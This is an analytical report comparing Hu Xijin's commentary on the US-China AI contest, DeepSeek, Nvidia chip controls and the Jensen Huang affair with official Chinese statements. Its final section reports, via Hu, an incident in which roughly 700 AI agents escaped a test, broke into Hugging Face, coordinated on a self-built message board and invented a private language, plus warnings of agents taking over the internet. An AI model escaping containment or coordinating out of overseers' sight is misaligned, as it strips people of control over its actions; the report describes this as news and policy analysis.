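# Hu Xijin on the US–China AI race, compared with the Chinese government's position

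## Who Hu Xijin is and what the Chinese government says about AI

Hu Xijin is a Chinese journalist and political commentator. From 2005 to December 2021 he edited the Global Times, a nationalist tabloid under the People's Daily, the main newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party. He now writes under his own name, mostly on the social network Weibo, where he had about 25 million followers in 2024. Foreign reporters have long quoted him for clues to the Chinese government's thinking. He now also comments on artificial intelligence (AI), including the Chinese company DeepSeek. How much his remarks reveal about policy depends on his standing in the Chinese system and on what the government itself has said about AI.

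### Hu's career and the Global Times

Hu, born in Beijing in 1960, studied at a military college in Nanjing and later took a master's degree in Russian literature. In 1989, while a student and still in the military, he joined the pro-democracy protests in Tiananmen Square, leaving before the army cleared it. He then went to work for the People's Daily, which sent him to cover the wars in Yugoslavia. In a 2016 Quartz interview, *Global Times editor Hu Xijin on US-China relations, press freedom in China*, he traced his support for party rule to those years. He had watched the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia fall apart, and he feared that China too might "lose control all of a sudden".

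Hu became deputy editor-in-chief of the Global Times in 1996 and editor in 2005, according to Quartz's *Inside the Global Times, China's hawkish, belligerent state tabloid*. The paper started in 1993 as a weekly and found its market in 1999, when a special issue on the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade sold 780,000 copies, almost double the usual number. For some editorials, Hu dictated his opinions to an editor, who put the text together, sometimes under the byline Shan Renping. In July 2016 one of these editorials mocked Australia as a "paper cat" and threatened a strike if it entered the South China Sea. Radio Free Asia's *Retiring China Global Times chief Hu Xijin is a tough-talking act to follow* noted that by the time Hu retired, some people were calling the paper "China's Fox News".

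When a Quartz interviewer suggested that the Global Times had two bosses, the government and the market, Hu accepted the description, which is sometimes attributed to him. He said the government mattered more on any given day because it could punish the paper. In the long run he thought the two were equally important, because a paper that lost its readers would lose its influence, and officials would then stop caring about it. The market was a real constraint because the Global Times covered its own costs from sales and advertising. In 2020 it made a profit of 24.5 million yuan on revenue of 176 million. A belligerent editorial could therefore be a hint from officials or simply a way to attract readers.

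Hu also said he knew what officials thought because he was a party member and former army man with many friends in the foreign ministry and the security department, and they met and talked often. "They can't speak willfully, but I can," he said. This account is the main source of his reputation for saying aloud what officials keep private, and it deserves some caution, since an editor gains from seeming well connected. Hu added that officials might share his view, but there was sometimes "a big gap between an idea and a policy", and some officials disliked him. He did receive orders to write particular editorials, though rarely by his account.

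### Whose words count as official

Analysts of China have long ranked public statements by the authority of whoever makes them. Godwin and Miller (2013), in *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, a study for the US National Defense University, examined how Beijing signals before it uses military force. They found three parallel ladders, which they arranged from highest to lowest:

| Leaders' statements | Official protests | People's Daily commentary |
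|---|---|---|
| Party general secretary; president or premier | Statement by the Chinese government | Editorial |
| Politburo member; vice premier | Statement by the Foreign Ministry | Commentator article |
| Head of a Central Committee department; minister | Statement by the Foreign Ministry spokesperson | Observer article |
| Provincial party chief or governor | Comment at a Foreign Ministry press briefing | Other quasi-authoritative commentary |

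All Chinese leaders are expected to present one position on foreign policy, so Godwin and Miller normally treat a leader's words as the consensus of the leadership. They trust the versions published by Chinese state media more than foreign reports, because officials have vetted the wording and the translation. Among newspapers, only the People's Daily is authoritative, and only in certain formats, such as editorials, which give the view of the party's Central Committee. Ordinary signed articles are not authoritative, even on the same page as an editorial. Commentary from Xinhua, the state news agency, is authoritative only if Xinhua marks it as authorized.

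The Global Times has no place in this hierarchy. The study dates from 2013 and deals with military crises, so it applies to AI by analogy. Its underlying rule, that a statement's weight depends on its format and the office that issues it, not on its tone, carries over easily enough.

Clyde Yicheng Wang, a political scientist who studies Chinese propaganda, describes more direction from above than Hu admitted to. In *Providing "Chicken Soup for the Soul"*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he ranks the People's Daily, Xinhua and the state broadcaster's news service at the top, papers such as the Enlightenment Daily one level down, and the Global Times lower still. The propaganda system sets the general direction of the Global Times' coverage, and the People's Daily can tell it to write on a given topic, so an attack on a foreign country "may (or may not)" reflect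 the state's intentions. In Wang's view, the paper's low rank is useful because officials can float a sensitive message there and keep their distance from it. On both accounts, a reader cannot tell from a Global Times editorial alone whether anyone in government stands behind it.

Until December 2021, Hu was the party-appointed editor of the Global Times, which could carry official signals but could not issue official statements. He left amid speculation that the central leadership wanted stronger "political guidance" over the paper, according to a profile by Lingua Sinica, a site that covers Chinese-language media. Other people have been responsible for the paper's editorials since then, so those editorials are not evidence of what Hu thinks. He could now be called a semi-official commentator. He holds no government post, but he has a long party career behind him and a very large platform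 that the authorities tolerate, despite occasional trouble with censors. Many readers still suspect that his posts carry special weight, though they formally rank below the Global Times.

### The official position on AI

China's official position on AI comes from its top leader. Xi Jinping, the party general secretary and president, announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Five days later, China sent the text to the UN Secretary-General with a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

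The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is a short list of principles with no enforcement provisions. It does not mention the United States or chips, but it refers indirectly to rivalry between states. The preamble asks countries to put "equal emphasis on development and security", and a clause on sovereignty opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's internal affairs. The initiative also asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent in developing and using military AI, but it does not propose a ban.

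The clause on equality bears most directly on the contest with Washington. In it, China says every country should have an equal right to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". The mention of social systems rules out treating a one-party state differently from a democracy. China also calls for sharing AI knowledge and making the technology open source, so that anyone may use and adapt it. It opposes ideological lines and "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. It also opposes barriers, and disruption of the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

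Diplomats use that last term for sanctions and trade restrictions that one country imposes on its own authority. A year earlier, the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and the sentence seems to refer to those controls. Still, the drafters framed the complaint as a general principle that would benefit all countries, including China.

In a separate clause on risk, China says governments should build a system for testing AI and sorting it by level of risk. It says research and development bodies should make their systems easier to explain and predict, and should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The clause does not define control or specify what a developer should do after finding that a system has escaped it. Elsewhere in the text, China supports United Nations talks on an international institution to govern AI, with a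 larger voice for developing countries.

Xi returned to these themes on 17 July 2026 in his speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It was his first in-person appearance at the event since it began in 2018 (Ma, 2026, *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*). He had previously made his most substantial remarks on AI in closed Politburo study sessions, and outsiders saw only summaries. Xinhua published the full speech in English (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026), so it counts as a vetted statement from the highest level.

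Xi named the United States once, as the place where scientists first proposed the idea of artificial intelligence in 1956. He otherwise referred to rivalry only indirectly, saying that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and that countries should together oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. He also endorsed open source again. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China found this notable because observers had begun to doubt that Chinese companies could keep giving away increasingly expensive and powerful models. She also saw a strategic motive, since free Chinese models could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

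Xi called for helping the Global South build its own AI capacity, to bridge the divide between countries and "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI". This was the warning that made headlines. (Ma quoted the official English "injustice" as "injustices".) Xi did not say what the old injustice was, but he had opened with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, so he probably meant countries' unequal shares in earlier technological revolutions. He offered 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, an AI-powered weather warning system for 30 countries, and the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body based in Shanghai. He was addressing a much wider audience than Washington, but the argument also helps China in its dispute with the United States, because it turns a quarrel over one country's access to chips into a question of fairness for most of the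 world.

Xi went further on risk than the 2023 text. He asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI, and to set up technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He said AI must remain "always under human control" and governments should keep refining their measures "to forestall loss of control". According to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in the DigiChina forum, this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She doubted that he meant quite what AI safety researchers abroad mean by it, since "controllable" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The Foreign Ministry's account of the day, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), includes the line about human control but omits the one about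 forestalling its loss. The account is condensed, so the omission may mean nothing, but it shows why the full text is the better source.

### "Small yard, high fence"

Chinese criticism of American technology policy repeatedly uses an American phrase, "small yard, high fence." The yard is the set of technologies that a government protects, and the fence is the strictness of the protection. Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks, two researchers at American think tanks, used the phrase in a 2018 article, *The Right Way to Protect America's Innovation Advantage*, which the magazine Majalla later republished. They credited it to Robert Gates, a former US defense secretary. Laskai and Sacks wanted a small yard because they opposed a general separation of the American and Chinese technology industries, which they thought would slow American innovation and hand markets to Chinese competitors.

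It became government policy four years later. In October 2022, within days of the first chip controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in a Washington speech on the administration's new strategy that the idea had circulated at think tanks and universities for years. "We are now implementing it," he said (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the Biden-Harris Administration's National Security Strategy*). The new restrictions covered the most advanced chips, the tools for making them and supercomputing. Sullivan called them "carefully tailored" and justified them on military grounds, citing uses such as hypersonic missiles and weapons of mass destruction. He used the phrase again in an April 2023 speech on economic policy. Some Americans thought the yard too small. In a set of responses that Brookings published, Oren Cass of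 the think tank American Compass argued for a full decoupling from China.

Chinese officials and state media quote "small yard, high fence", which Sullivan offered as proof of moderation, to accuse the United States of walling other countries out. The phrase appears in neither the 2023 Initiative nor Xi's 2026 speech, although both contain the objection. When Xi criticizes "overstretching" national security, he is in effect denying that the yard is small. The slogan had been in public use in the United States for years before it became a Chinese complaint, so a commentator who repeats it need not have taken it from an official.

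## What Hu has said about DeepSeek and chip controls, set beside official statements

### DeepSeek in early 2025

Hu wrote about DeepSeek on Weibo on 28 January 2025, a day after the Chinese start-up had upset stock markets around the world. Its new open-source model rivalled those of the leading American developers at a lower cost. Investors began to question how much American companies were spending on AI, and US and European technology stocks lost nearly $1 trillion in value.

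According to Bloomberg's *Chinese Cheer DeepSeek as Tech Victory in Face of US Curbs*, published the same day, Hu wrote that DeepSeek "shook the myth of America's invincibility in high tech". He thought it had put an "explosive question mark" over the American approach of developing technology through enormous investment, and he praised it as the first Chinese start-up to change a whole industry's expectations so deeply. Like other users, he also posted DeepSeek's answer to a question about the fall in Nvidia's share price. The answer listed six possible causes and concluded that DeepSeek was not one of them.

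Bloomberg also quoted a Weibo user, not Hu, who wrote that American containment and the ban on advanced chips had "failed completely". It printed only short excerpts from Hu's post, which concern American prestige and spending. He may have discussed the chip controls in the rest of the post.

A week later the Global Times, by then under other editors, published an editorial titled *DeepSeek proves 'small yard, high fence' cannot hinder innovation* (2025), which addressed policy questions that the excerpts from Hu leave open. The newspaper argued that DeepSeek proved attempts to suppress Chinese technology were "ultimately doomed to failure", and that the controls had backfired because a shortage of chips had pushed Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods. It also rejected the idea of a zero-sum contest and proposed that the two countries work together on ethical standards for AI,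 rules for cross-border data, and defence against cyberattacks.

Hu and the editorial writers were equally pleased about DeepSeek but drew different lessons from it. Hu concluded that the American lead over China was less secure than people had thought, while the editorial writers used DeepSeek to argue for a change in American policy. Hu does not propose cooperation in the excerpts, which is weak evidence that he never proposed it.

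Even the Global Times published grounds for disputing the claim that DeepSeek proved the controls useless. On its opinion pages that February, Zhao Minghao, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, conceded that DeepSeek's success had also depended on computing power from Nvidia chips, and that many of its engineers had interned or worked at American companies. Zhao (2025), in *Drop the "Win-Lose" View and Advance AI Together*, called the relationship between the two countries' AI industries symbiotic. If he is right, DeepSeek shows that a company can do a great deal with limited hardware, but it is weak evidence of how a company would fare without any American hardware.

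The Foreign Ministry was far more reserved than Hu. No ministry comment on DeepSeek's breakthrough has been found from those first weeks. When reporters asked in February 2026 about an American official's claim that DeepSeek had trained a model on Nvidia's chips, spokesperson Mao Ning replied that China had repeatedly stated its principled position. The ministry made a fuller statement that September, and Hu quoted it.

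### The H20 and H200 approvals

The H20 is a chip that Nvidia deliberately weakened so it could be sold in China under American rules. The Trump administration stopped those sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. On 15 July, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian declined to discuss an individual company when asked about the decision, and repeated that China opposed turning technology and trade into political weapons, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*.

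Three days later the Commerce Ministry gave a longer answer, which the newsletter Pekingnology translated in *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (2025). Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had said the approval was part of a deal in which China resumed shipments of rare-earth magnets. The ministry instead said Washington had "taken the initiative" to announce the sales, so that China owed nothing in return. It asked the United States to give up its "zero-sum mentality" and lift other restrictions, and complained about new American guidelines aimed at Huawei's Ascend chips.

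No known post by Hu discusses the H20 approval, though he writes so much that one may exist. In nationalist comments on the messaging app WeChat, readers wrote that Washington was selling the H20 only to hold Huawei back, and that China should reject Nvidia altogether. Niutanqin, a semi-official blog with a state-media background, took a milder view and cited Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as proof that business leaders wanted open supply chains. The China Council for the Promotion of International Trade, which had hosted Huang in Beijing, reposted the blog's commentary on its WeChat account. Such a repost is better evidence of official approval than a commentator's general reputation, because an identifiable body chose to circulate a particular text.

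In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip roughly six times as powerful as the H20, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The Foreign Ministry responded the next day that China had always favoured mutual benefit through cooperation, according to the Global Times report *US Approves High-Performance Chip Exports to China* (Ni and Ding, 2025). No comment by Hu on this approval has been found either.

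By then China was limiting purchases itself. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security flaws in the H20, including alleged functions for tracking the chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied wrongdoing. From August, Beijing in effect barred the chip. In January 2026, the week Washington formally approved the H200, Chinese customs officers told brokers that it could not enter the country, and officials told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. The officials gave no reason and did not say how long the order would last, according to *Sources: Chinese Customs Not Allowing Nvidia's H200 Chips In* (De Zheng, 2026), a Deutsche Welle article based on Reuters reporting.

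Outsiders suggested that Beijing might have been protecting Chinese chipmakers or holding out for larger concessions before Trump's visit. In *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Angela Wang and Isabella Delach, student analysts at Georgetown University, found support for the first explanation in Chinese newspapers and policy commentary. One side of the debate they describe wanted the H200 because Chinese companies were short of computing power. The other feared that Washington could cut off supplies again, that imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers, and that programmers would become even more dependent on Nvidia's software. Chinese experts also objected to the American terms, which included outside testing of the chips and a cap on Chinese purchases at half the volume sold to American customers. One complaint, in Li and Li's *US Conditionally "Clears" H200 Chips*, was that Washington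 wanted everything at once.

The policy allowed exceptions. Wang and Delach report that Beijing authorized 400,000 H200s for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But in November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese side had not released them, according to a Reuters report that the Global Times repeated.

These limits complicate the official position, because Chinese spokespeople denounced American restrictions on chips while other Chinese officials were restricting the same chips, mostly without a public explanation. An informal commentator with good contacts would be especially useful to outsiders here, but nothing by Hu on China's own limits has surfaced.

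### Two columns in September 2026

Hu's fullest statements on the AI contest are two columns on the website of Phoenix, a Chinese media company. He wrote the first, *The US Is Truly Anxious* (2026), on 9 September. The day before, three American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another company's model. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also warned that there would be no tomorrow if China won in AI.

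Hu and the government made the same claim in response to the accusation. Hu quoted Mao Ning, who had said that day that Chinese AI was the product of self-reliance in science and technology, and that the United States should stop making false accusations. He added his own argument that Europe and Japan could buy the best chips and use every American model freely, yet neither had built general-purpose models as competitive as China's. This is a reasonable argument that a country also needs other things, such as engineers and a large market, but it does not answer the charge, because a company with excellent engineers can still copy.

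Speaking for the ministry, Mao had asked the United States to stop. Hu went much further and discussed how China could make it stop. He took the American reaction as a measure of Chinese success and warned readers not to expect Washington to follow rules, since ruthlessness was "the nature of imperialism". He agreed that the two countries needed to communicate, but he wanted China to answer every American sanction in kind and to use its strongest leverage when necessary. He credited Chinese strength with making Washington back down the year before.

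Official diplomacy that month emphasized dialogue. Xi and Trump met in Washington about two weeks after the column and agreed to hold a government dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a session planned for November. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The state broadcaster's *A "Turning Point" for AI in China and the US?* (CCTV News, 2026) presented the channel as an important breakthrough and compared it with the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington. Hu had allowed for talks, so his column does not conflict with any of this, but a reader who relied on it would have expected a much more hostile month.

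Hu discussed the chip controls in *The US Tried to Suffocate China and Lost Its Own Breath* (2026), published on 13 September. Three American technology leaders had just called for slower AI development, and he treated their alarm about safety partly as a sign of American weakness. He wrote that the United States had cut off chips to secure a lead of a full generation, but had repeatedly failed. Chinese companies, he argued, had used fewer chips, lower-precision arithmetic and cleverer designs to reach the same level as American models at a fraction of the running cost. Four days earlier he had put the gap between the two countries' best models at a few months, so "the same level" was probably an exaggeration.

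He then compared American AI to a huge brain on a feeble body, and also called it a "deformed child" and a lame duck. The body stood for electricity, manufacturing, supply chains and practical uses, which he thought China was developing alongside its models. He cited 602 million Chinese users of generative AI at the end of 2025.

Apart from the insults, this is close to what officials say. The Commerce Ministry had said in July 2025 that "suppression and containment lead nowhere", and Mao Ning said in November 2026 that Chinese progress came from independent innovation and open cooperation. Hu also took little risk in admitting that China was short of computing power, since the People's Daily had published an interview in 2025 that acknowledged the shortage. The main difference is that officials claimed the controls could not stop China, while Hu claimed that China had already caught up.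 He also plainly described a contest that the United States was losing, whereas Xi had told the Shanghai conference in July that AI should not be one country's solo performance.

### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

Hu wrote more about Jensen Huang than about any chip. Huang, who was born in Taiwan and grew up in the United States, had lobbied Washington to let Nvidia sell to China. In late October 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence believed China's Ministry of State Security had recruited a businesswoman to target him. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. Nobody has independently verified the allegation, and China denies it. Huang admitted to an affair on 8 November, resigned on 12 November and returned as chief executive on 23 November.

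The Foreign Ministry called the spy claim groundless and a smear on 30 October and again on 9 November, according to China.com's *Was the Woman in Jensen Huang's Affair a Chinese Spy?* (2026). On 12 November, Mao Ning said the United States should stop inventing spy stories as a pretext for technology restrictions, according to Zhang's *Nvidia CEO's exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech* (2026).

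Hu's first column on the affair, *A Way for the Democrats and the Establishment to Get at Huang, and Then Trump* (2026), appeared on 9 November and blamed American infighting. He thought Huang had lobbied for chip exports out of conviction and in Nvidia's interest, and that suspecting a lover's influence was petty. He expected Huang to keep his job, because the United States was a capitalist country and nobody from Wall Street to the Pentagon would want Nvidia damaged. He doubted that the woman was a spy and, citing his own training in intelligence studies, claimed that Chinese agencies never ordered women to seduce targets. But he also joked, as no government spokesperson could have, that he rather wished she were one, since it would prove how formidable Chinese intelligence was.

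The next day, in *Jensen Huang Is a Victim of America's Partisan Fighting* (2026), Hu quoted the ministry's denial and agreed that the affair had nothing to do with China. He was also pleased that Chinese censors had left the gossip alone, noting that people could make up whatever they liked apart from the denial.

Hu changed his explanation after Huang resigned. On the evening of 12 November, in *Huang's Resignation Will Profoundly Affect Chinese People in America* (2026), he called the resignation almost a "national security coup" against business and said the American establishment had achieved its aim of removing an ethnic Chinese from the top of the country's most important company. A day later, in *Huang's Tragedy Is a Warning to All Elite Chinese in America* (2026), he argued that Huang fell fundamentally because of his ethnicity, since Elon Musk had behaved far worse and survived.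 He also wrote that American laboratories treated their best Chinese researchers as "consumables", and that anyone who wanted to achieve something great should leave the country in good time.

The ministry had complained about spy stories and trade restrictions. Its reported remarks contain nothing about Huang's ethnicity and no advice to Chinese scientists abroad, so Hu's comments differed from the ministry's in substance. The Chinese public was moving in the same direction as Hu, so this difference does not show that he was passing on a private official view. *From "Pure Love Warrior" to Political Victim* (Koetse, 2026) traced how discussion on Chinese social media moved from Huang's treatment of his family to Washington power struggles and anti-Asian feeling. After Huang testified to Congress in December, Ren Yi, a popular blogger who writes as Chairman Rabbit, described the hearing as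 "Washington putting a Chinese person on trial", according to *China reacts to Jensen Huang's congressional grilling* (2026). Analysts in the Global Times had also said that Huang's Chinese descent was a reason politicians found him an easy target.

Hu also made his argument to foreign readers. On 13 November he posted on X two New York Times articles about Huang and mocked their quality. Phoenix reported in *Hu Xijin Criticizes the New York Times's Jensen Huang Coverage* (2026) that Musk had responded, but Musk's one-word "yes" was a reply to another executive's comment in the thread.

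When Nvidia reinstated Huang, the Global Times called the spy allegations a "political witch hunt", and the British China scholar Steve Tsang said Beijing "could not have been happier" (Cole, *Chinese state media celebrates Jensen Huang's Nvidia return*, 2026). Three of the ten leading topics on Weibo that morning concerned Huang, according to the Global Times' own survey of the online reaction, *'Even a short drama wouldn't dare to script it'* (2026).

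Hu shared the pleasure but expected little from it. He spent most of *Hu Xijin on Jensen Huang's Reinstatement* (2026) attacking Taiwanese politicians and media for having abandoned Huang. Near the end he wrote that American chip controls on China would become stricter whether or not Huang returned, so the mainland would gain nothing. This was more sober than the celebrations around him and consistent with the news that the US Commerce Department was preparing a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely in other countries. But Hu wrote only of the American blockade. He did not mention the H200s in Hong Kong that China itself had not released, which the Global Times had reported eleven days earlier.

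### The statements side by side

Many of the differences between Hu and the government are in tone. For example, "joke" in his column and "false accusation" at a ministry briefing express the same denial. Where they differ in substance, Hu usually adds a claim or a demand to the official position, and none of his documented remarks contradicts it. The two clearest matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because Hu was quoting the ministry in both. In the table, "stronger claim" means that Hu took the official point further, and "no statement found" means only that one side of the comparison is missing.

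| Event | Official statement | Hu's statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's breakthrough, January 2025 | None found from those weeks | DeepSeek shook the myth of American invincibility | No statement found (official) |
| H20 approval, July 2025 | Washington acted on its own initiative and should lift other restrictions | None found | No statement found (Hu) |
| H200 approval, December 2025 | China favours mutual benefit through cooperation | None found | No statement found (Hu) |
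| China's limits on both chips, from July 2025 | Nvidia must explain the H20's security; no public reason for limiting the H200 | None found | No statement found (Hu) |
| Distillation charges, September 2026 | The accusations are false; Chinese AI comes from self-reliance | Quotes the ministry and agrees | Same claim |
| Response to American pressure, September 2026 | The accusations should stop; the two countries will hold talks on AI | Talk, but answer every sanction in kind | Stronger claim |
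| Effect of chip controls, 2025–26 | Containment leads nowhere; China progresses through its own innovation and open cooperation | China has already matched American models with fewer chips | Stronger claim |
| Spy allegation, November 2026 | It is a groundless smear | Quotes the ministry and agrees | Same claim |
| Huang's resignation, November 2026 | Washington uses spy stories as a pretext for restrictions | Huang fell because he is ethnic Chinese | Different claim |
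| Huang's return, November 2026 | None found | Chip controls will tighten anyway | No statement found (official) |

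## Whether Hu discusses catastrophic risk, and what the state says about it

Most of Hu's known remarks on AI concern rivalry with the United States or, more recently, jobs. He has also discussed catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass harm, for example by escaping human control or helping someone make weapons. He wrote about loss of control on two consecutive days in September 2026, when he treated it as an American problem, and again in November.

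### Hu on loss of control

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called on developers to control the pace of the most advanced AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him the same day. One reason for alarm was an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which its models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models.

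Hu described the incident the next day, in the column that compared American AI to a huge brain on a feeble body. By his account, about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of isolation, built a message board, exchanged 70,000 messages and worked together for nearly two months before OpenAI intervened. He wrote that AI was becoming self-aware and showed "signs of betraying humanity". He also passed on Amodei's warning that within 6 to 12 months such groups of agents might be able to take over the whole internet.

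Hu blamed the American way of building AI. He thought a clever, expensive brain with nothing useful to do would get bored and make trouble, whereas Chinese AI was being developed through use in banks, factories, power grids and hospitals. He did not explain why useful work would make a system safer. The opposite is at least as plausible, since a system that runs a power grid can do more damage than one confined to a laboratory.

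He went further on 14 September in *Amodei Wants the AI Slowdown to Be a Cage for China* (2026), calling the risk of losing control "already imminent". He accepted that Amodei wanted to remove that risk, and that control methods were not keeping up with computing power. He wrote that people he knew had installed OpenClaw, an AI agent, on a separate computer so that it could not steal their bank passwords. He also repeated stories about agents founding a religion and inventing a private language, but admitted that not all were confirmed.

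But the column was mainly about geopolitics. Amodei had also asked Washington to tighten chip controls, punish distillation and protect American models from theft, and Hu concluded that the slowdown was meant to hold China back. He had some grounds for this. *Brakes or No Brakes on AI, China Gets Dragged In* (2026), by the Chinese news site Guancha, reports that Amodei wanted any near-term slowdown to preserve the lead of the United States and its allies. It also reports that Amodei proposed eventual coordination between governments with different political systems, which Hu left out.

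Hu dismissed as "pure nonsense" the argument that Chinese open-source models are more likely to escape control because users can alter them. He gave no technical reply, saying only that its proponents were helping Amodei put pressure on China. He did not consider whether these models might make loss of control a Chinese problem too.

His remarks in November were broader. Feng Ji, the producer of the Chinese video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, had published an essay on AI, which Phoenix summarized in *Feng Ji's 8,000-Character Essay on AI* (2026). Feng suggested that AI might have begun to control the world four years earlier, without violence or self-awareness, because competition forces people to keep buying chips and electricity for it. Hu replied on Weibo that people must prevent AI from becoming "humanity's cancer", according to Phoenix's *Hu Xijin: Beware of AI Becoming "Humanity's Cancer"*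 (2026). He stressed that he had said "prevent" and did not think AI was already a cancer.

In Phoenix's paraphrase, Hu also said that corporate interests and competition between countries created a real risk of AI escaping control and doing harm. He did not limit this claim to American companies, at least as Phoenix reported it. He wanted governance to advance together with development, but saw protecting jobs as the urgent task.

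The results for four Chinese search terms show how far the counterexamples go:

| Term | In Hu's known remarks |
|---|---|
| Loss of control (失控) | Columns of 13 and 14 September 2026; Phoenix's paraphrase of his November post |
| Superintelligence (超级智能) | None found, though he discusses artificial general intelligence |
| Human extinction (人类灭绝) | None found; the nearest phrase is "humanity's cancer" |
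| AI safety (AI安全) | None found as a set phrase, though he mentions a safety test |

Nor does any known post discuss AI helping someone to make biological or chemical weapons.

### Jobs and war

Hu has written more often about jobs than about catastrophic risk. In August 2026 he announced a boycott of dramas generated entirely by AI and opposed the large-scale use of driverless taxis, as the technology site Kuai Keji reported in *Hu Xijin Opposes AI Dramas and Mass Robotaxis* (2026). He feared that society would divide into a few owners of capital and technology and a majority without secure work, and so go down an "uncontrollable" road, by which he meant inequality rather than runaway AI.

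In October Hu insisted that AI would never replace most jobs because people would not allow it. *Will AI Soon Replace Most Jobs?* (2026) called for protecting some occupations and for higher taxes on AI companies that outcompete workers. By the end of November he was less confident, and told readers not to expect enough new jobs to appear naturally, as they had after earlier technological revolutions. Mass unemployment could do great harm, but these arguments are about who benefits from AI that works as intended.

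Hu has also discussed the possibility of war over AI. In his column of 9 September, he attacked a report from the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. By his account, the report said Washington should consider striking Chinese data centres if China seemed likely to reach artificial general intelligence first. Hu wanted Chinese commentators to warn that China would strike targets in the United States in return. The danger he described came from governments competing for AI, and he did not mention loss of control.

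### What a failed search can show

Hu discussed loss of control on 13 September. Someone who had read him only up to 9 September could have reported that he never had, and might already have been wrong. Global Voices, in *China's top nationalist influencer Hu Xijin silenced for over a month*, reported that he usually posted about a dozen comments a day, or more than 4,000 a year. If he raised a subject in 40 of them, someone who read 30 at random would have about a three in four chance of missing it.

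Nobody sees a random sample of Hu's posts. Foreign reporters quote a handful, mostly on rivalry, and Chinese websites republish the ones likely to attract readers. Some posts also disappear, including the one on economic policy that preceded his long silence in 2024. Finding no posts about catastrophic risk is therefore weak evidence that he never discussed it, especially for the years before 2026.

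A keyword search for 失控 may turn up ordinary malfunctions, and it may miss a post like Hu's on "humanity's cancer" if he used other words. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a 2025 glossary from Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing about AI. In general use, the word can mean that a machine has stopped following its rules or that people can no longer manage it.

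### What officials and party media say

Chinese officials do discuss loss of control over AI. Xi Jinping called for measures to prevent it in his July 2026 speech. The AI Safety Governance Framework also lists it as a risk. A national standards committee issued this technical guidance in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, has spoken publicly about the much broader subject of AI and national security.

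China's Defence Ministry addressed catastrophic risk from AI in March 2026, when a reporter asked about the American military's demand for unrestricted use of the technology. Its spokesman, Jiang Bin, warned against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies. His answer, published as *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI* (2026), also called for avoiding "technological runaway". Like Hu, the ministry brought up the danger while criticizing the United States.

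Party media said more after the Hugging Face incident. On 24 July the website of Qiushi, the party's theoretical journal, published *Who Will Take the Blame for AI's Possible Loss of Control?* (2026). It reported a growing view that loss of control was "no longer science-fiction imagination" but a real risk, and cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that humans would lose control completely. It also cited Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who thinks people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines.

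Six days later Zhejiang Propaganda, a commentary column run by the party's provincial propaganda department, called loss of control "a real scenario that could play out". *When AI Can Do Almost Anything, What Should People Do?* (2026) warned that a gap in one country's regulation could become a disaster for everyone, and admitted that governments were still far from getting ahead of the risk. Both articles come from party institutions, though neither is a formal statement of government policy.

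The Global Times is weaker evidence of the government's position. In September 2026 it reported that three Anthropic researchers had warned that "out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within this decade" (translated by David Cowhig, 2026, in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*). It added that the researchers did not consider the threat imminent but thought AI was advancing much faster than expected. The newspaper was relaying a story from the American news site Axios, so the report shows that editors were willing to print such a warning, not that the government agreed with it.

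Hu agrees with the Chinese government that catastrophic risk exists, and his habit of blaming the United States has official precedents. Seven weeks before his earliest known comment on loss of control, the Qiushi article argued that Washington paid too little attention to safety, and it presented the OpenAI incident as the result.

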